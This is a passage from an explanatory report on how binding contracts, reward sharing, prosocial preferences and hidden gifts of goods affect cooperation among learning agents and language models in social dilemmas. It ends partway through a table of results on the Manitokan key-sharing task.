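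## Does cooperation hold when agents can promise payments in advance?

Binding promises of payment can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But if each agent writes its own promises, it has an incentive to favor itself, and the group can still earn less reward than it could have. Cooperation is easier to reach when one agent proposes an agreement that takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

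A binding promise is a conditional gift that the giver can't withdraw once the recipient has acted, so it needs an enforcer. In the theory, this is a court. In the experiments, it is the program that runs the game, which adds and subtracts the payments. The experiments therefore show how agents act when they can rely on promises, but they don't test whether agents would keep promises without enforcement.

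### When each agent writes its own promises

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) analyzes a two-stage game. In the first stage, all players announce at the same time what they will pay one another for each combination of actions. In the second, they play the original game with those payments added. Everyone knows all the payoffs, writing a promise costs nothing, and a court can see every action.

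Jackson and Wilkie show that rational players can fail to reach an efficient outcome under these conditions when several agents act and make promises, because each uses its promises to steer the others. Many economists had expected such players to reach an efficient outcome by paying for any action that is worth more to one agent than it costs another.

In their example, two agents decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent, and a second adds 3 for each. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

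| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that each agent promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing (the amounts are only for illustration). The payments cancel out if both contribute, and the game becomes:

| | Agent 2 contributes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | 1.1, 1.9 |
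| **Agent 1 does not** | 1.9, 1.1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now does better by contributing, whatever the other does, but agent 1 can gain by changing its promise. It still offers 2.1 if both contribute, but only 1.1 if agent 2 contributes alone. That changes the bottom-left cell to 2.9, 0.1. Agent 2 still does better by contributing, so it contributes. Agent 1 now does better by not contributing, and it ends with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

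Agent 2 has the same incentive. If both rewrite their promises this way, they get a game of Chicken, in which each wants to be the one that doesn't contribute.

No other pair of fixed promises is stable in this game. Whatever agent 2 promises, agent 1 can promise to return all of it and to pay 1.1 if agent 2 contributes alone. This guarantees agent 1 a payoff of 2.9. Agent 2 can do the same, but their payoffs never total more than 4, so at least one agent always receives less than 2.9 and would gain by changing its promise.

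Jackson and Wilkie find that side payments produce efficient outcomes in some games, including some versions of the tragedy of the commons, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good. Side payments can even leave a game with only inefficient equilibria when it had an efficient one without them. The journal version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), keeps the main conclusion that full information and free contracting do not guarantee efficiency.

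The failures arise mainly with two players, and Jackson and Wilkie report results closer to full efficiency with three or more. The example suggests that this is because either of two players can cancel everything the other promises by handing it back, while a player in a group of three can't hand back what the other two promise each other.

The timing of offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* studies two-player games in which an efficient outcome is already an equilibrium without binding offers. It finds that this outcome remains an equilibrium more often when players make offers in turn than when they make them simultaneously. This result doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium without offers.

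### One contract that everyone must accept

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a different form of binding promise in reinforcement learning. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, and every agent accepts or rejects it. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game. The contract sets zero-sum transfers that depend on the state and the agents' actions, and it can include a one-off payment for signing. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

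Their example uses the same prisoner's dilemma as the earlier sections, with a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **A defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Signing is also better for both agents, because each has an expected payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

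In the public goods example, agent 1 gained by cutting its own payment while still benefiting from agent 2's promise. A contract prevents this because it requires acceptance, so neither agent can change one side of the deal alone.

However, the proposer can take nearly all of the gain. B gets −2 without a contract, so it will accept any terms that leave it slightly better off. A can ask for a signing payment of almost 1, which leaves A with nearly 0 and B with nearly −2. Both agents still cooperate and the total is the prosocial −2, but A earns about as much as it would by exploiting a cooperator.

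Christoffersen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. It covers any Markov game in which every agent sees the full state, provided that the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. The theorem uses subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, even at points the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as refusing to clean a river under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile. The theorem states that every such equilibrium gives the prosocial outcome, and the proof has three steps:

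1. The proposer can earn at most the highest possible total minus what the others would get by rejecting, since otherwise at least one of them would reject.
2. It can earn exactly that much with a contract that heavily fines any departure from the prosocial policies and collects the surplus through signing payments. A contract with a lower total would leave less for the proposer.
3. These terms leave the others indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If they reject, the proposer can offer each of them slightly more, so an equilibrium in which they turn down all such contracts can't exist.

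The last step doesn't always hold, because acceptance has to be unanimous and an agent that expects another to reject can't change anything by accepting. If every agent always rejects and then defects, none can gain by acting differently, so this is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge the same bad equilibrium in their own version of contracting. The theorem must therefore also assume that agents accept any contract they would gain from if it took effect. That is a mild assumption for a rational agent, but a learner whose partners reject everything never experiences what happens when a contract takes effect.

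The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the right to propose can pass from agent 1 to agent 2. Agents can then choose their actions to improve their position in later negotiations, which lowers the total reward. They conclude that designers who want fairer results may have to limit the size of transfers, which could also lower the total reward.

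### What the learning agents worked out

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents, running each setting five times. The researchers decided which behavior would trigger a payment and who would pay, and the agent proposing the contract chose only the size of the payment.

Agents had trouble learning to use contracts in the larger games. To judge a contract, an agent has to know how the group will behave under it, and the group learns how to behave only by playing under the contract many times. With ordinary training, a proposer might give up on a good contract because the others had not yet learned to respond to it. A two-stage method called MOCA was developed to address this. Agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. Their behavior in the game is then frozen while they learn which contracts to propose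 and accept.

The table compares the results with those of a central controller, trained to maximize the group's total reward.

| Environment | What the contract pays for | Range of the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each defector pays the others | 0 to the number of agents | Best possible total, with or without MOCA |
| Public goods | Agents pay for whatever they do not invest | 0 to 1.2 per unit | Ordinary training kept up with the controller; MOCA fell short |
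| Harvest | An agent pays for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 | No benefit with two agents; with more, MOCA at least matched the controller |
| Cleanup | The others pay for each piece of waste an agent removes | 0 to 0.2 | MOCA at least matched the controller; ordinary training struggled with four and eight agents |
| Emergency merge | An ambulance pays cars that stay behind it | 0 to 100 per unit of distance | Both forms of training roughly matched the controller |

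Contracts clearly beat independent learning in every setting except two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough room to stay out of each other's way. Contracts sometimes beat the central controller too, because the controller often failed to find the best policy. It has to choose a joint action for the whole group, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

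In the public goods game, an agent gets back only part of what it invests, and that part shrinks as the group grows. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if the payment exceeds 0.4 with two agents and 0.85 with eight. The agents learned this even though the proposer was not given the thresholds.

But the designers had already solved much of the problem. The Harvest contract defines taking an isolated apple as the harmful act, which Lupu and Precup's agents would have had to discover themselves. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they built the contracts by hand, and they leave finding useful terms automatically to future work.

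Acceptance was also less strict in MOCA's training than in the theory. While agents learned to propose and accept, the program sampled two agents other than the proposer and counted only their votes. In a group of eight, five agents had no say in each decision.

In larger prisoner's dilemmas, a total reward close to the maximum does not prove that the agents cooperated. When some agents cooperate and others defect, each cooperator gets 0 and each defector gets one more than the number of agents. With eight agents, full cooperation gives a total of 64, but seven defectors and one cooperator reach 63. The second outcome is an equilibrium under any contract with a payment between 1 and 8, because the lone cooperator prefers the payments it receives to the 1 it would get by defecting, and each defector still does better than it would by cooperating.

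Contracts clearly outperformed gifts. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents could give gifts in a final step after both had acted. Giving at that point could only lower the giver's reward, and agents with gifts did no better than the usual equilibrium of mutual defection. In a stag hunt where a lone hunter gets 0, contracts helped, but agents with gifts did no better than independent learners. This agrees with the earlier finding that gifts don't help when hunting alone carries little risk.

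### When language models write the terms

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues let the agents decide more of the contract. Each language model proposes payments tied to particular actions, and the models then vote for every proposal they approve of, with ties broken at random. The winning contract takes effect only if all players accept it, and the program then enforces it. For comparison, the models can also propose a mediator, a published rule that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. A typical mediator cooperates if all players delegate and defects otherwise.

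The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game for three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more while the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players pick a number from 2 to 5 and the one with the lower number takes a bonus from the other

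In the table, 0 is the average reward when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are rescaled from the published averages.

| Game | No mechanism | Repeated play with one partner | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
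| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. Repeated play did best in the trust game, and it also needs no enforcer.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced weaker ones. The average rose to 0.99 under repeated play and to about 1.00 under mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Contracts therefore have an advantage over plain reciprocity in mixed groups that include weak players, but the two work about equally well among models that do well under a given mechanism.

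The models often proposed contracts that supported cooperation. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts were less reliable in the trust game, where Claude's made cooperation stable 83% of the time and the other models' did so 50% to 67% of the time. For mediators, in the simpler cases of the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of proposals.

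A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognize it. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players then accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen had more trouble with mediators than with contracts, because they didn't consistently delegate to the winning mediator. Once a contract is in force, a player only has to compare its payoffs, which seems easier for weaker models.

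Like the language models in the donation games, these models were not trained on the games' rewards. The result therefore shows that they can find suitable terms by reasoning about payoffs, but not that an agent could find them by trial and error.

The agents did not always share the gains evenly. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. With contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The uncertainty on Claude's figure is large (±0.62), so a few very lopsided contracts may explain its low average. Being free to refuse a contract protects an agent only if it can recognize terms that are bad for it, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

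Contracts were also the least effective mechanism in a stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check. The average reward was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms. Much of the shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen. The researchers suspect that contracts are too complicated for the weaker models to reason about.

### Trading shares of future reward

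Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that to write contracts that pay for actions in a large game, agents would have to specify transfers for every combination of actions in every state. Agents could instead buy shares of each other's future rewards, and Schmid and colleagues suggested a marketplace for doing so.

For example, suppose A and B swap half of their rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator earns −3, so each ends with −1.5. If both cooperate, each still gets −1, and if both defect, each still gets −2. The contract with a payment of 1.5 gives the same payoffs, but swapping rewards doesn't require the agents to define defection.

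Each agent has to acquire a share of the other's reward, because a share changes the incentives of the agent that holds it. Suppose that only A acquires half of B's reward. If A cooperates, it loses 1 of its own reward and B gains 2, half of which goes to A, so A breaks even. B holds no share of A's reward and still gains by defecting. Paying B to cooperate would change B's incentives directly, but buying shares in B gives B no reason to cooperate. For that, B has to hold a share of A's reward.

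Pricing the shares is also difficult. Half of B's reward is worth −1 if both agents defect and −0.5 if both cooperate, so its value depends on how the trade changes their behavior. An agent that has only seen mutual defection cannot learn the higher value from experience. Willis and colleagues avoid setting a price by having agents commit to give away fixed proportions of their future rewards, in a single agreement made before the game. Like the other schemes, this one needs enforcement. They leave the method open, suggesting that concern for reputation may be enough in some settings and that others will need legal contracts or similar safeguards.

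## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays?

The results here assume the simplest commitment from the previous section, in which, before the game starts, each agent fixes the fraction s of its environment reward that it will keep, and it passes on the rest. In the running prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is in each agent's interest once they all pass on a third of their reward. Larger groups usually have to share more. In the standard stag hunt, sharing makes joint hunting easier to reach, but joint foraging remains an equilibrium.

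### A third is enough in the prisoner's dilemma

The calculations for the two example games in this section are this report's own. With two agents, an agent that earns r while its partner earns r′ ends with

$$s\,r+(1-s)\,r'$$

The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3s, −3(1 − s) |
| **A defects** | −3(1 − s), −3s | −2, −2 |

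If B cooperates, A does at least as well by cooperating when −1 ≥ −3(1 − s). If B defects, the same is true when −3s ≥ −2. Both conditions give s ≤ 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A is indifferent, so it has to pass on more than a third of its reward to prefer cooperation.

The two conditions agree because cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. After sharing, the agent loses only s of its own reward and gets back 2(1 − s) through its partner. Unlike an unconditional gift, a share of the partner's reward grows when the agent helps its partner earn more. The fraction that must be shared also stays the same if every payoff is ten times as large, whereas a MATE token would have to grow tenfold.

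### The self-interest level

Willis and colleagues call the largest fraction that agents can keep while cooperation is still the best choice the self-interest level, written s\*. With n agents, each keeps s and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i'=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

A dilemma counts as resolved only if every agent does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. This is stricter than requiring a good equilibrium, because agents must have reason to cooperate even without trusting each other. A high s\* means a little sharing is enough, while a low s\* means agents have strong reasons to defect.

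In their definition of a social dilemma, an agent's cooperation always raises the group's total reward, so some amount of sharing is guaranteed to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. If each of the n agents keeps 1/n of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, they all receive the group's average, and anything that raises the total also raises each agent's own reward. The self-interest level therefore lies between 1/n and 1.

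It usually falls as the group grows. Suppose that cooperating still costs an agent 1 and still earns the others 2, now split among n − 1 of them. Cooperation pays when s ≤ 2(1 − s)/(n − 1), which gives

$$s^*=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Two agents can each keep 2/3 of their reward, three can keep 1/2, and eight can keep only 2/9. In a larger group, an agent's cooperation is worth just as much to the group, but the agent gets a smaller share of each reward it helps to create.

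### Sharing with the agents that matter

Equal sharing can waste reward on agents that have no influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent send different fractions to different recipients. They look for the scheme that maximizes the smallest fraction any agent keeps of its own reward, and call that fraction the general self-interest level.

A linear program calculates how much reward the agents must share. It chooses the fractions of reward that each agent keeps and sends to the others, which can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each agent. For every agent and every combination of the others' choices, one constraint requires cooperating to give that agent at least as much reward as defecting. With n agents there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these constraints, or 1,024 for eight agents. The program maximizes the smallest fraction that any agent keeps while meeting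 all of them. On a laptop, solving the program for one test game took 0.02 seconds with 8 agents and 86 seconds with 17, and the time roughly tripled with each extra agent.

How much the agents save depends on who affects whom. The table shows the results of Willis and colleagues' formulas for eight agents with the running game's payoffs.

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Kept under equal sharing | Kept under the best scheme |
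|---|---|---|
| One neighbor in a ring | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| All the others equally | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Everyone in a circle, but half as much with each step away | 2/9 | More than 1/3 |
| One central agent, which in turn affects all the others | 2/9 | 2/9 |

In the ring, each agent needs to reward only the neighbor whose choice affects it, so the group can grow without anyone sharing more. In the circle, agents need to share only with their two nearest neighbors, since those farther away have their own neighbors to motivate them. The central agent in the last row can't limit its sharing this way, because it has to motivate seven others out of one reward.

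The smallest transfers that make both players cooperate are not necessarily fair. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each and triple one player's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation earns 9 and 3. Each player can then keep half of its own reward. The richer player needs to send only 1/18 of its reward to make the other cooperate, but it would defect if it kept the remaining 8/18. If that surplus also goes to the poorer player, each ends with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest adding an invented player, "the lawyer", to collect the surplus and pay it back only to agents that had cooperated.

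### Estimating the level in Harvest and Cleanup

Large games have too many policies to compare one by one, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They first train independent PPO agents without reward sharing, adding players one at a time, until the agents settle into selfish behavior. Then they lower s in steps and continue training. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they observed.

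The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish policies, so sharing has to move them out of a bad equilibrium. The table shows the average totals over five runs with seven agents.

| Fraction kept | Weight of own reward against each other agent's | Total in Harvest | Total in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 to 1 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 5 to 2 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 510 | 4,613 |
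| 0.22 | 5 to 3 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that agents could keep no more than 0.29 to 0.33 of their reward in Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 in Cleanup, so they had to pass on about 70% to 75%. Seven agents in the prisoner's dilemma above could keep 1/4, so the two games require about as much sharing as that one or slightly less.

The Harvest result is clear, because the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Cleanup estimate depends on the researchers' choice of threshold. They ruled out 0.29 because its p-value of 0.06 fell below their cutoff of 0.1, but they would have kept it under the more common cutoff of 0.05. Five runs are too few to settle such a small difference.

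This method can show only that these learners left their selfish equilibrium, not that cooperation is the best choice against every possible policy. Agents that had first trained alone, and had no selfish habits to unlearn, needed somewhat less sharing to learn to cooperate, but they learned more slowly.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones reward every agent. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. A purely selfish agent should therefore eat green mushrooms, but PPO agents learned to do so only if the researchers added players gradually. The obstacle was credit assignment, which sharing does not remove, and sharing slightly lowered the total reward.

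### Why sharing cannot rule out joint foraging

In the standard stag hunt, where a lone hunter gets −6, equal sharing produces these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| **Agent 1 forages** | −2.5, −2.5 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 hunts with probability p, hunting is at least as good for agent 1 when

$$2p-2.5(1-p)\ \geq\ -2.5p+(1-p)$$

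This gives p ≥ 7/16, half the 7/8 that an agent needs without sharing. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward, the threshold is 7s/8, and joint hunting becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium when s is below 4/7. Sharing moves part of the lone hunter's loss to the forager, which makes hunting less risky and foraging less safe. Wang and colleagues' unconditional gifts could not do this directly.

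Joint foraging nevertheless remains an equilibrium. An agent that switches to hunting alone loses 7 and leaves its partner's reward at 1. Any agent that gives some weight to its own reward will therefore forage if it is sure that its partner will. This game has no self-interest level, since a lone hunter lowers the group's total from 2 to −5. In the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues analyze, a lone hunter loses only 1 and raises the other agent's reward by 2, so agents can keep up to 2/3 of their own reward.

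### Training an agent to value its partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer, in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, get the same incentives without moving any reward. The designer trains agent i to maximize

$$U_i=(1-\alpha)R_i+\alpha R_j$$

With two agents, this equals sharing with s = 1 − α, except that a designer can change one agent and leave its partner selfish.

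To see what this achieves, suppose that each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, picks the better action, and adjusts the belief to what it sees. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt, see each other hunt, and continue. If both start below, they forage and continue that way. Otherwise the result depends on how quickly each agent adjusts. If all starting beliefs are equally likely, the standard game gives:

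| Agents with α = 1/2 | Certain to end in hunting | Certain to end in foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 77% | 22% |
| One | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| Both | 32% | 19% | 49% |

Changing one agent halves the share of starting points that are certain to end in foraging. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that changing one agent helped almost as much as changing both when they trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on the stag hunt with various losses for hunting alone. They also prove that a high enough α makes joint hunting the only stable result from any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1. In the standard game, α must reach 1, at which point the agent ignores its own reward completely.

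One agent's influence depends on its position. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network where each played the stag hunt with its neighbors. Changing the central agent made joint hunting much more likely when the other four were linked only to it, but changing one agent did little when all five were linked to one another.

Even making all five agents value each other's rewards failed in the weak-link game, where each agent chooses how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. An agent that works harder than the least active one loses reward for the extra effort and helps nobody, like a lone hunter, so caring about the others' rewards gives it no reason to raise its effort first.

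Two grid games show that exploration also matters. In one, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 to both agents. Agents moving at random often pick mature plants, so they discover the benefit of waiting, and having one prosocial agent helps. In the other, a stag chases the nearest agent, and both agents must catch it at once. Early in training, the chased agent usually runs into the stag alone and learns to stay away from it, and having one prosocial agent brings little benefit.

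### Inequity aversion: guilt and envy

An agent can also care about the gap between rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain human behavior. Each agent learns from

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

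Here α is the penalty for earning less than other agents, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β is the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Agents in a Markov game rarely earn rewards at the same step, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for less.

In the running prisoner's dilemma example, guilt removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator but not the fear of being exploited. A lone defector is 3 ahead, so guilt lowers its payoff from 0 to −3β, and exploiting a cooperator no longer benefits the defector once β reaches 1/3. The victim is behind, so guilt doesn't change its payoff, and envy lowers it. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. Sharing a third of the reward removes both the temptation and the fear because it also compensates the victim.

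Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 reward from the agent imposing it and 50 from the target. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, since the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead was to make more apples grow for the others. Envy did not help there, because a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

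In Harvest, the roles of guilt and envy were reversed. Guilt brought a small improvement, while a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining agents that took too much. However, the fines also destroyed much of what the group gained.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. An agent that strips a patch of apples normally experiences the damage much later, but guilt or a fine lowers its reward immediately. Inequity aversion therefore helped with credit assignment as well as with the conflict of interest. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt works only if most of the group has it.

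### Judging another agent's reward from one's own

All of these methods require the other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, published in October 2026, removes that requirement. Each agent trains a network to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then feeds another agent's observations and actions into the same network to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate replaces the other agent's true reward in a preference such as inequity aversion.

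The researchers used the estimates in two ways. The first adds the preference to the agent's reward. The second leaves the reward unchanged and reinforces the agent's actions more strongly when the others did better than expected. Each final result comes from eight runs.

In Escape Room with five agents, using estimates of other agents' rewards worked as well as using the true rewards. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best versions with estimates reached the maximum total reward of 17. An agent that has left through the door has learned that leaving is worth 10, so it can estimate the same reward for others who leave. Agents whose preference also gave weight to their own outcome reached only about half the maximum.

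In Cleanup, agents using estimated rewards produced about as much as agents using true rewards. With inequity aversion, the agents using estimates did better, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much. The researchers explain that a cleaner looks poor if others count only the apples it has eaten so far. Their agents corrected for this by also estimating what each agent could expect to earn next. The agents using true rewards in this comparison had no such forecast, so the advantage may come from the forecast rather than from replacing true rewards with estimates.

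The most productive Cleanup group, whose agents saw true rewards and valued the average reward of the others, gathered about 1,530 apples. Two of its five agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned nothing. The inequity-averse group that used estimated rewards gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples.

In Harvest, the best version using estimated rewards doubled the total of selfish agents. Agents that saw true rewards and valued the others' outcomes produced even more, although nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the prediction network, which had to learn from images and gave too much weight to the large penalty for being hit by a beam. Inequity aversion with true rewards did far worse, ending at an average total of −1,935, because agents stopped harvesting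 or fired at each other. Hughes and colleagues' success with envy in Harvest therefore does not carry over reliably to another learning algorithm and a larger group.

The method also struggled when agents saw only part of the map. Inequity aversion then collapsed in Cleanup, mainly because the forecasts of future reward became misleading. Valuing the others' average outcome and using the estimates only to reinforce actions still worked.

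The main experiments assume that an event is worth the same to every agent. When two of five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as highly, the group still produced about as much as it did with true rewards, but no method gave those two more apples. During training, agents could also still see each other's observations and actions, which is more than an outsider could normally see.

### What sharing costs the learner

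The more of its reward an agent passes on, the harder it is for the agent to tell what its own actions achieved. Suppose that n agents earn rewards that vary independently and equally, and one of them is trying to learn how an action affects its own reward. Sharing shrinks that effect to a fraction s and mixes in the others' variation. To measure the effect equally well, the agent needs more experience than without sharing, by a factor of

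$$1+\frac{(1-s)^2}{(n-1)\,s^2}$$

With seven agents, the factor is about 2 at s = 0.29 and 7 when everyone receives the group's average. This calculation leaves out agents' effects on each other, but it suggests why it makes sense to share as little as possible. In both Harvest and Cleanup, Willis and colleagues got their best results from fresh agents at the estimated self-interest level rather than with a fully shared reward. They offer the same explanation, and add that a fully shared reward can produce "lazy" agents, which collect their share of the group's reward while contributing little. Hughes and colleagues note that the problem grows with group size.

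Agents that share reward must still learn to coordinate. In Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward earned less in total than one agent had earned alone, so all seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way.

### Who would agree to it?

A designer who controls every agent can set the level of sharing. Changing only one agent is riskier. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that values both rewards equally always cooperates, so a selfish partner defects and leaves it with a reward of −3. Each agent needs to know that the other will share too, so Willis and colleagues assume a binding agreement.

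Even then, an agent may refuse to sign an agreement that makes both agents cooperate. In one version of Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 4, so an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway would get 1 less by signing.

In other cases an agent gains by committing alone. Adding 3 to every payoff in the running game gives two defectors 1 each and a lone defector 3. If A then pledges slightly more than half of its reward to B, B does better by cooperating, because this lowers B's own payoff by 1 but raises A's by 2. A still defects, and each ends with about 1.5 instead of 1. With the original payoffs, the same pledge would give B the same incentive to cooperate, but B would end with −3 and gain nothing from the share, because A's reward is never above zero. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change how much agents must share, but it can change whether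 an agent would want a share.

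## Can agents learn to hand over goods rather than reward?

In every scheme described so far, agents give each other a number that counts as reward. Agents can also hand over things from the game itself, such as food or a key. They have learned to swap food and to leave a key for another agent, but usually only after the designers made these behaviors easier to discover. When giving something away meant losing its value, agents mostly stopped making one-way gifts, just as they do with gifts of reward.

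### What changes when the gift is a thing

A gift of reward benefits the recipient immediately, whatever the recipient does, while a key is useless until the recipient carries it to a door. The giver of a key therefore depends on the recipient's skill and waits longer for any benefit in return. But unlike an unconditional gift of reward, a key can change what the recipient does, because it makes only one course of action more rewarding.

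A good can also be worth more to the recipient than to the giver, and less patient agents can then gain by repaying each other. In the donation game, the required discount factor is the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. This is 1 for a zero-sum gift of reward but 1/8 for an apple worth 1 to its owner and 8 to someone else.

Finally, an agent can pass on a good unseen by leaving it on the ground. Another agent can find it later without knowing who left it, or whether anyone did, but a third agent may take it first.

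### One key for two doors

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards study unseen transfers with a game called the Manitokan task. They named it after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

Two agents share a four-by-four grid with two doors and one key, all in random positions. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. It can move, turn, pick up the key, drop it, or use it to open its own door. An agent that opens its door earns an individual reward r. If both doors open, each agent also receives a collective reward of 2r and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 150 steps.

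An agent that opens its door and keeps the key earns r. If it drops the key and its partner uses it, the agent earns 3r in total. The agent loses nothing by dropping the key, because it has no further use for it once its door is open. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive either, since at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, a collective reward that arrives 50 steps later is still worth about 1.2r. A purely selfish agent should therefore drop the key, and if it doesn't, the reason is a failure of credit assignment, not selfishness.

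The connection is hard to learn because dropping the key increases the collective reward only if the partner can use it. If one agent leaves the key with probability d and the other then opens its door with probability u, the average collective reward is 2rdu. If either probability is zero, raising the other does not increase this reward. Each agent has to learn its part while the other is still learning, and an agent that drops the key before opening its own door may also lose its individual reward.

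The partner's behavior does little to help an agent learn to give. A partner that finds the key can't tell whether another agent held it first, so it can't recognize the gift or repay the giver.

### Agents that learned to keep the key

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, most of them designed for groups of agents and all with a form of memory. They ran each algorithm 10 times with different random seeds, and each run trained on 32 parallel copies of the game for 10,000 episodes.

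With every algorithm, the trained agents ended up earning the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random. Some groups completely stopped dropping the key. Others learned to open their own doors but kept the key. In one case the two agents took turns, with one dropping the key more often while the other dropped it less.

Part of this failure may have little to do with sharing. When a single Q-learning agent had the key and one door to itself, it never got above 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings. Three of the group algorithms (VDN, QMIX and QTRAN) also build on Q-learning, and their agents did not reliably open even their own doors. The agents that learned to open their own doors but still kept the key are better evidence of a failure to share.

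The researchers then varied what the agents could observe and what earned them reward. They applied the first two changes in the table to several algorithms, and the rest only to plain policy-gradient agents that could see their past actions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents see whether their door is open and whether they hold the key | All still below random play |
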